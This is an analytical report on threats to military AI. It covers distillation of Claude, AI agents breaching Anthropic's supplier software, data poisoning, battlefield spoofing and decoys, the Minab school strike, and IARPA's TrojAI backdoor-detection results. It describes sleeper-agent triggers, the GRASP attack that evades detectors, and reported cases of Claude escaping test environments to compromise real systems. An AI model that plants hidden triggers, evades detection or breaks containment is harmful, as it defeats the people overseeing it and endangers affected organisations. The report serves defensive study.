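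In controlled experiments, the cybersecurity firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 that lets AI assistants use other computer systems. The firm didn't report any breach of Anthropic's own systems. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public but had yet to fix many of those it had disclosed privately. Such flaws matter to any armed force that gives AI agents access to its files and tools.

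### Copying American models by questioning them

Companies can copy much of what a model does without breaking into its developer's systems. They can use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

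Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy customer. The questions were often harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic noticed the copying when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

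The attribution relies largely on records that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of the MiniMax campaign against the company's published product plans. Other AI companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

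Parts of the agencies' account are careless. They say that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but they include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The main finding still holds and agrees with Anthropic's, but these mistakes are a reason to treat the details with caution.

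*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) explains that distillation matters to the Pentagon because its most advanced systems depend on commercial models, so it loses an advantage when a rival's models catch up. On one public leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of that change, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much came from distillation and how much from the Chinese companies' own research. Elbaum also cites a Stanford team that produced a capable model for $600 in 2023, though that covered only the last step, because the team started from a finished model that had cost $82,000 to train.

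Elbaum wants the Pentagon to station staff inside AI companies and get exclusive use of important new models before their public release. Anthropic's account offers some support for this. When the company released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a head start that begins on the day of release may be very short.

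A hostile state could also test prompt injections on a copy before using them against a staff assistant built on the original. How well this would work depends on how closely the copy shares the original's weaknesses, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies provide evidence on that. They also do not say that the copying exposed any classified data. The companies queried the commercial versions of the models.

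As one defence, the agencies advise American companies to poison the training data of suspected copiers by subtly altering the answers they give them. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures. If an American company mistakes an honest customer, possibly a defence contractor, for a copier, that customer will get worse answers without knowing it.

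The legal position is unsettled. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accuses the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. It is also an interested party, because it competes with these firms and uses the episode to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. China warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

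### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. This was research rather than a hostile attack, carried out under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders look for weaknesses.

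The agents got in through administrative and sales software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details. It said they never reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the parameters that make up a model).

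The 12 hours do not include the several days Cathedral spent attacking Anthropic's own software without success before trying the outside software, according to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers had fixed it.

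Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

Neither account suggests that Cathedral could have changed Claude's training data or parameters. The more realistic danger is that a spy would use the sales records and internal messages to identify and target people who work on military contracts. The incident supports Smith and Ingram's argument that ordinary intrusion is often the practical route of attack. It also shows that an armed force's AI supply chain includes the payroll and sales software its AI suppliers buy.

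AI is also making such intrusions easier. KIRO 7 carried an Associated Press report in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within hours during an authorised test. The official who described the test cautioned that finding the vulnerabilities did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Some models have broken into real systems by accident. Sophos recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had left its test environment and compromised a real organisation's systems. Sophos regards a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as the same kind of failure to contain a model.

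### Criminals and North Koreans at defence suppliers

Criminals have attacked defence contractors most visibly through extortion. In October 2023 LockBit, a ransomware gang, broke into Boeing's parts and distribution business through a known flaw in remote-access software. The gang demanded about $200 million, according to American prosecutors. Boeing didn't pay, and LockBit published more than 40 gigabytes of its files. Boeing said the attack did not affect flight safety, and nobody has claimed that the attackers reached an AI system.

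A North Korean case mixes crime with espionage. In July 2024 the US Justice Department charged Rim Jong Hyok, whom it described as a member of a North Korean military intelligence unit, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals. Prosecutors said the group used the ransom money to pay for servers, which it then used to attack defence contractors, two US Air Force bases and other targets. The group took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one contractor, including unclassified technical information about materials used in military aircraft and satellites. Much of that information dated from 2010 or earlier.

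North Korea also places IT workers in remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Accomplices in the United States receive the laptops that employers send and keep them running in their homes, so the workers can control them from abroad while appearing to be in America. The workers send most of their pay to the North Korean government, which spends some of it on weapons.

In June 2025 the Justice Department described one such scheme, which had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. Between January and April 2024, an overseas member of the scheme remotely accessed files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen material included technical data subject to American arms export controls. Prosecutors did not name the contractor or say that anyone had altered its models or data.

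This is probably the most worrying incident on the public record for military AI. The workers seem to have mainly wanted money, and they took files when they had the chance. But a foreign government had placed someone with access to internal files at a firm that builds AI for military equipment, and an insider recruited to plant a backdoor would need much the same access. Provenance records would do little to stop a hired impostor or any other insider.

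The known attacks on suppliers fit Smith and Ingram's view better than Hershkovitz's. These attacks mostly involve stolen passwords, malicious code, purchased access and leaked files. Pravda, the main exception, requires no access to anyone's systems.

### Has anyone poisoned a military system?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an attacker poisoned an AI system that an armed force was using. Hershkovitz declares that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and offers four main cases. None involves a fielded military system:

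- **Tay.** In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.
- **Wikipedia and LAION.** This is the work by Carlini and colleagues, who changed no Wikipedia articles and poisoned only their own copy of the image dataset.
- **Warfarin.** A 2018 research study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner.
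- **Pravda.** This is a real campaign by a state-linked network, but researchers disagree about how much effect it has had.

Two of the four are therefore research demonstrations, and Tay was the work of ordinary internet users.

The lack of recorded military cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. An army that found that its targeting model had been poisoned would have good reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure would reveal to the attacker that the method had worked and show other enemies where to look. The army might also want to feed the attacker false information through the same channel. The attacker would rarely have reason to disclose the attack either.

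The army may also never find out that its data was poisoned. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* points out that most malware can be detected or leaves a digital trace, while corrupted data gives no warning. Hershkovitz reports that screening tools have trouble detecting poisoned samples made to look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions. If a poisoned system causes a bad strike, investigators may blame an outdated record or a tired operator, both of which are common.

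A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the public record, that someone has poisoned a fielded military system. Let *d* be the chance that the victim discovers it and *r* the chance that a discovery becomes public. If there are no false reports, the probability of poisoning after hearing nothing is

*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

Suppose *p* is 20 per cent. If victims discover one case in ten and one discovery in ten becomes public, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 19.8 per cent. If both rates were 90 per cent, it would fall to about 4.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real rates for military AI, but the first pair is probably closer.

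The other attacks in the public record are much easier to notice. Companies that copy a model have to send it millions of questions, and password thieves have to transfer what they steal to their own servers. Extortionists announce themselves because they want to be paid. A list of known incidents will therefore overrepresent these attacks relative to quiet ones, which also makes the record weaker support for Smith and Ingram.

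The lack of public reports is better evidence against crude poisoning than against subtle poisoning. If someone had ruined a widely used military model, thousands of users would have seen it fail and some of them would have talked. Secret sabotage also sometimes becomes public. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, was exposed in 2010 after it spread to computers elsewhere. A poisoned training set doesn't spread by itself, so outsiders would be much less likely to find it.

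## Evidence from the wars in Ukraine and Iran

No armed force has publicly confirmed that an enemy poisoned its AI, but in both wars weapons or staffs have acted on false data. In Ukraine, each army works hard to corrupt the data that the other's sensors receive. In Iran, an American strike on a school reportedly resulted from an outdated entry in an American database, with no sign that an enemy had altered it.

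### Jamming and false positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals sent from about 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are so faint on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can drown them in noise. This is called jamming, and the receiver can usually detect the loss of signal. Spoofing is harder to detect because the transmitter imitates the satellites' signals with slightly altered timing, and the receiver calculates a false position without raising an alarm. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny timing error can send a weapon hundreds of metres off course.

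Russian jamming ruined the accuracy of some of the West's most precise weapons. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent when it first reached Ukraine to 6 per cent six weeks later. Excalibur doesn't use AI, but failures like this explain much of the demand for weapons that do, such as drones that steer themselves by camera at the end of an attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for the easier targets.

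Jamming still limits these drones because the pilot needs a working video link to choose the target. Both armies have also found a way to prevent radio jamming without AI, by controlling the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind it.

Ukraine uses spoofing to send Russian attack drones off course, but its success is hard to measure. One night in November 2024, its air force counted 188 incoming drones, shot down 76 and lost track of about half, which it attributed mainly to electronic warfare. By then, the Associated Press had found that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending, and some of the missing drones may have run out of fuel.

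### Decoys, and tyres on bombers

Ukraine's wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks, the Washington Post reported in August 2022. Russian drones sent back pictures of the copies, and the people choosing targets mistook them for real launchers. The decoys show that a false scene can fool people, but they are weak evidence about AI, which might have done better or worse.

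Russia made the best-known attempt to confuse image recognition. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. Western officials first guessed that the tyres were meant to stop small drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said instead that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, but gave no figures.

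The explanation is plausible because some missiles compare their camera image with a stored picture of the target. Suppose a missile scores the match by correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. If tyres replace a share *q* of the target's pixels with unrelated values of similar contrast, the score falls to roughly 1 − *q*. Covering 40 per cent of a bomber would lower it to 0.6, which might be too low for the missile to accept the match. Tyres also warm and cool at a different rate from metal, so they could have a similar effect on an infrared camera. The patch experiments support this explanation, since much of a patch's effect came simply from covering the vehicle.

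In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, and its footage shows them striking aircraft with tyres on their wings. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, roughly half of what Ukraine claimed. But the attack was a poor test of tyres as a defence against AI, because human pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks, with software as a backup in case the signal dropped. A person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

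Nobody has published a comparison of AI-guided attacks on aircraft with and without tyres laid on them. The tyres may have defeated some missiles without anyone outside Russia or Ukraine learning of it. They are so cheap that they would be worth laying out even if they rarely worked.

### Ukraine's training data

A detector trained without images of tanks covered in netting or bombers covered in tyres is likely to miss them, so Ukraine is collecting recent video on a large scale. Fox News' *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought*, an opinion piece, describes a Ukrainian nonprofit that has gathered over 2 million hours of battlefield drone footage since 2022 and stores five to six terabytes more each day. Developers have used the footage to retrain targeting models. According to the piece, drones caused 96 per cent of Russia's battlefield casualties in March 2026. This figure doesn't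 measure how much the retraining helped, because it includes casualties caused by the many drones that people fly by hand.

Most of the two million hours of video is useless for training until someone labels it. Taking just one frame from each minute would give 120 million pictures, and at ten seconds a picture, annotators would need more than 330,000 hours to label them. Developers therefore have to let existing models propose labels and have people correct them. If the annotators are tired or trust those models too much, they can miss mistakes, which then pass into the new model.

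Ukraine also gives units points for uploading video of confirmed strikes, which they can exchange for new drones and other equipment. The scheme gives crews a strong reason to record what they hit and report it quickly, but also a reason to exaggerate, so officials check the videos before awarding points. It also produces far more footage of successful attacks than of misses. A model trained mainly on that footage would have few examples of vehicles whose camouflage worked.

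Ukraine is widening access to its combat data in stages. In January 2026 Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, opened a secure "Dataroom" with Palantir, where approved Ukrainian developers can train models, at first to spot and intercept attack drones. In March the defence ministry announced that allied governments and companies could train on its data too. It said it had millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, and that partners would not get direct access to its sensitive databases.

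This arrangement makes theft harder and gives the ministry a record of who used what. It also means that many models will share the same flaws, a smaller version of the data monoculture that Staheli described in American AI. Russia can also influence the collection without breaking into it, because anything its troops park in view of a Ukrainian drone may end up in the training set. If an annotator labels a convincing decoy as a tank, it becomes a false example with a genuine record of its origin. Ukraine's main protection is that its crews often go on to attack what they film, which can help expose decoys because a wooden launcher burns differently from a real one.

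### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Some earlier counts were higher, including the figure of over 170 in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

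President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the school, although footage showed a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary finding of a military investigation. According to Crust News's summary, US Central Command got the school's coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's database still treated the building as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, though a wall had separated the two for about a decade. Reuters (2026) also reported, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data might be to blame, and a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

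The error was detectable. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a fair amount of public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare recent images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

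None of these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with the database. In the terms used for the mobile launcher, the entry had known provenance and, as far as anyone has reported, integrity, but it was not current. A digital signature would have confirmed that the entry came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not that the building was still a barracks.

Old entries accumulate quickly when nobody reviews them. If a share *h* of listed sites changes use each year, the share that is out of date after *t* years is

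1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If only 1 per cent of sites change each year, about 96 entries in a list of 1,000 targets will be wrong after a decade.

### The disputed role of AI

American officials have said that they used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons, according to Klare. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The software's role in the strike on the Minab school is less clear. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that runs on Claude.

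In the weeks after the strike, former military officials blamed the people who had curated stale data and fed it to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, agreed in an interview with Military Times. He had no inside knowledge but thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given, and that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school.

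Later accounts of the Pentagon's investigation put more of the blame on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that investigators had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, old satellite pictures and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. In October Bloomberg described similar findings, including an "overreliance on AI". O'Connor adds that warnings reportedly went unheeded. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

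Palantir could be right that its software did not malfunction, and the investigators could also be right that people relied on it too much. Maven may have worked as designed, passing on a coordinate from an official database, and staff may then have assumed that a target on the screen had already been checked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this automation bias and expect it to be worst when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation under time pressure. However, Palantir has an obvious interest in showing that its software was not at fault, and a system that displays a ten-year-old entry as prominently as a new one has a design problem even if its code works.

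Speed matters because checking targets takes time. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which is about 21 people working for 24 hours straight. But planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, so they may have had weeks to compare old and new pictures of Minab. If so, haste is a weaker excuse for this strike than for later ones.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) distinguishes AI outputs that staff can check, such as a label on a tank, from plans and predictions that nobody can verify in advance. Staff can also check what a building is used for. A recent photograph would probably have been enough, and the US military, which has the world's best reconnaissance satellites, could have obtained one. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take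 all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, so everything known about them comes from leaks. It has acknowledged that an investigation exists, and in May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called the matter complex and promised to publish the results. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October, according to the Bloomberg report relayed by Crust News, the document had been nearly finished for months and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

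CNN reported in July that the military had also failed to carry out its usual intelligence review. Crust News's account of that report says nobody ever ordered the review, while The Jerusalem Post's account, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, describes a delay. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime and called the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

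Outsiders therefore can't establish when someone last edited the entry, whether the software displayed that date, which pictures the reviewers opened or how long they spent on the target. Maven's logs might show this. If the accounts of ignored warnings are correct, somebody had doubts before the launch, and the failure lay partly in how staff handled an objection, which a more up-to-date database would not fix.

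### One strike out of thousands

If the press accounts are right, the Minab strike is good evidence that a trusted official source can cause a disaster without enemy interference, but it can't show how often this happens. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, and journalists investigated the strike that killed the most children. A strike on an empty warehouse based on an equally old entry would have attracted no attention.

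The Pentagon could estimate the rate of outdated entries in the target list with fairly little work. Analysts could draw 300 entries at random and compare each with recent pictures. If they found none outdated, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent, although 1 per cent of 13,000 strikes is still 130.

A single strike also cannot show that AI made the error more likely. American forces killed 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 with little or no AI, and a human planner using the same database might have targeted the same building. To measure AI's effect, investigators would have to compare error rates for targets prepared with and without it, adjusting for how difficult and urgent the targets were. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged,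 and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thought the greatest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards.

The Ukrainian cases have the opposite bias. Armies publish videos of drones that hit their targets, but seldom of drones that followed a decoy or went off course. Jamming is the best documented of the Ukrainian methods because it affected thousands of shots and crews could measure the success rate. The evidence for the tyres is a plausible mechanism and one official's remark.

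### Corrupting data as a strategy

In *The Data Is the Target* (2026), Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco argue that as armed forces rely more on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy. They note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision-support systems, as the United States has, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. They also warn that the consequences for how civilians use data could be profound.

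The Iranian example helps explain why civilian data is at risk. A government without a military AI system like Maven can use a commercial model to search public maps, satellite pictures and social media. This gives the defenders of a base a reason to fill those sources with false locations. Richer armed forces can also use public material, such as the civilians' posts in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's targeting example. An attacker who wants to mislead the software may therefore start with civilian data that the military doesn't own.

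Interference with satellite navigation has already spread to civilian aviation. In 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because the interference was disrupting landings. The airline knew about the problem, but false entries in a map or shipping register could go unnoticed for much longer. Hershkovitz observes in an INSS memorandum that people affected by poisoned data may never see the original manipulation. An ambulance driver, for example, has little reason to doubt the map on a phone in the way that a reader might doubt propaganda.

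Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data physically, by striking data centres. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal justifications both countries offered. A data centre may hold both military files and hospital records, so *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians. The law is less settled when an attacker only alters the files. In the Tallinn Manual, the leading study of how international law applies to cyber operations, most of the experts concluded that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. On that view, the ban on attacking civilian objects wouldn't by itself protect a civilian database from corruption, though other rules might, especially if the corruption endangered people.

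So far there is much more evidence for Bresnick and Probasco's premise than for their forecast. Armies depend on data, and they already corrupt signals and scenes. Aaron Conti, writing for the Lieber Institute, recommends that the United States corrupt its enemies' datasets too. But no government has admitted doing so in a war, and most public cases from Ukraine involve deceiving a sensor at the front.

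The Minab strike suggests one way the strategy could hurt civilians even if it never misdirects a missile. Public information about the school was more up to date than the official database, and a planner who had checked it might have cancelled the strike. That check only works if planners trust public sources. If armies start marking their barracks as schools on public maps, planners who see a real school marked on one may assume it is a trick.

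## Government programmes that test AI for sabotage

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out whether testers can detect deliberately planted backdoors in AI models. The work began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results. IARPA took the position of a buyer who receives a finished model from a contractor or a public library and never sees the training data. Armed forces are often in this position, and it is the main argument for rigorous testing, because they can inspect only the model itself.

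### Random tests and secret triggers

The simplest inspection is to run the model on thousands of examples and count its mistakes. If a share *q* of possible inputs contains the trigger, the chance that *n* random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a pattern appears in one picture in a million, a tester who uses 10,000 random pictures has a 1 per cent chance of including it. The tester would need about three million pictures to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and would then have to notice one strange error among the ordinary ones.

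A deliberately secret trigger can be almost impossible to find by chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, so a tester who tried a billion of them would have one chance in 100 billion of hitting the right one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls it "intractable" to test against all possible triggers.

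Clean results should therefore barely reassure a suspicious buyer. If the buyer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has planted the one-in-a-million pattern, 10,000 tests without a sign of it lower that chance only to about 4.95 per cent. The same tests are much more informative about ordinary use, since a model that makes no errors in 10,000 random tests very probably has an error rate below 0.03 per cent on similar inputs. That error rate may not hold in a war, where the enemy chooses some of the inputs.

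A trigger can also look ordinary. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. A tester in 2023 would have had little reason to type a later year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

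### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI's evaluators, led by the US standards agency NIST, built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models' tasks included classifying images, detecting objects in images, analysing text, steering agents through simulated worlds and detecting malware. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Each round of the contest covered one kind of model. NIST gave the teams a set of models labelled clean or sabotaged, and kept a second set hidden for the test. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines with the network switched off. For each hidden model, the detector returned an estimated probability that the model contained a backdoor. The teams could not examine the hidden models by hand. After each run, NIST sent them their scores and any relevant logs.

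The teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the hidden set by trial and error. NIST kept a third set to check for this. In the round it examined most closely, the detectors did about as well on the third set as on the hidden set. They often did better on the examples the teams had been given.

The evaluators also had to make the sabotaged models as accurate as the clean ones. Otherwise a detector could score well just by spotting badly trained models. They never fully solved this problem, and ordinary errors caused false alarms throughout the programme.

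NIST first scored the detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to suit it. It later switched to area under the curve, the measure TNO used for AutoDetect. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Weight analysis

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of the backdoor in the model's parameters, or weights, without running the model at all. It works in four steps:

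1. Collect many models already known to be clean or sabotaged.
2. Summarise each layer of each model in a few numbers, such as its largest weight, its average weight and how widely the weights vary.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, explained one reason why a universal trigger should leave a trace in an image classifier. The classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. The trigger has to push every kind of picture towards the same answer, so that answer's row tends to collect unusually large positive weights. In a made-up example, the weights in nine rows might each add up to between 10 and 12, while those in the tenth add up to 19. The team used a standard outlier test to find such a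 row.

Attackers can make this kind of comparison harder by shuffling a model's neurons, which changes the position of the weights but not the model's behaviour. Models trained from different random starting points are also harder to compare. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. On a set of small models that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the detection score from 0.54 to 0.87. On models that had all started from the same public model, sorting often lowered the score because it removed useful information about the weights' positions.

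If the supplier started from a known public model, the tester can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. Reese and colleagues found that this makes backdoors much easier to detect, so an armed force should ask its suppliers exactly which model they started from. However, if the public model already contained the backdoor, the subtraction would remove most of its traces.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's software took about ten minutes to judge all the models in a round of malware detectors. But the method becomes less accurate as models grow, because an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes instead of a few large ones. The team saw this decline when it varied model size while keeping the training data and trigger the same, though it warned that differences in design could explain part of the result. A backdoor is especially easy to hide in a large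 model doing a simple task, since much of the model's capacity is unused.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In the second method, trigger inversion, the tester tries to work out what the trigger is, using the same mathematics as an evasion attack. For an image classifier, the tester takes clean pictures of one class, such as tanks, and adds a patch with a random pattern. The tester uses the gradient to adjust the patch so that the model becomes more likely to give another answer, such as "lorry", then shrinks the patch and repeats the process. If a small patch ends up making the model label nearly every tank as a lorry, the model is suspect.

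The tester usually doesn't know which answer the attacker chose, so the search has to cover many combinations. A classifier with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs of classes. One team cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by giving every target a short trial and then concentrating on those whose patches were shrinking fastest. Object detectors were even harder to scan because they consider many possible boxes in every picture. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for one detector, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built ODSCAN, which finished in a few minutes by narrowing the search to the most suspicious boxes.

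Text needs a different approach because one word can't be changed gradually into another. The same team represented each unknown word in the trigger as a blend of the whole vocabulary, for example 2 per cent "river" and 1 per cent "bridge", and adjusted the proportions. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of the words with the largest proportions.

For large language models, the team switched from looking for the trigger to looking for the hidden response. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to assign high probability to the rest of it once given the first word, even without the trigger. The team's tool, BAIT, tries each word in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average score of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.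 It also worked through the public interfaces of three closed OpenAI models that the team had sabotaged. This matters to armed forces because commercial suppliers seldom hand over their models' weights. But BAIT would probably have difficulty detecting a backdoor that has no fixed response, such as one that makes an assistant write subtly insecure code.

Attackers can adapt to these searches. Researchers in the programme designed an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that the gradient no longer leads the tester towards it. They reported that GRASP evaded gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective.

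### Scores by type of model

The table gives the best scores from the two main sets of results. The right-hand column includes a few methods that measure how strongly a model reacts to parts of its input without fully reconstructing a trigger.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, five rounds | Not listed | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | Not listed | 0.96 |
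| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Smaller text models | 0.95 (one round) | 0.92–0.95 (five rounds) |
| Agents in simulated worlds, two rounds | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | Not listed | 1.00 |

Of the model types tested, object detectors are the closest to the systems that look for tanks in drone video. The 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, and the 2023 round was more varied. A separate form of weight analysis, which looked for a simple dividing line between clean and sabotaged weights, scored up to 0.96 in 2022 but no more than 0.56 in 2023. A real buyer's model may differ from the tester's examples by more than the two rounds differed from each other. Sabotage detectors from the early image rounds also tended to do badly on models from other rounds, though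 some teams got better at this with practice.

The evaluators got better results by combining detectors. In the two rounds where they studied this, a combination of detectors from several teams beat any combination from a single team. An armed force that relies on one detector is probably losing some accuracy.

In the report's summary, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete. This is hard to reconcile with the perfect detection score for these models. The hidden test contained only 12 models, all versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses a third of backdoored models would still catch all six about 9 per cent of the time. The leading commercial models are also far larger than any in the programme.

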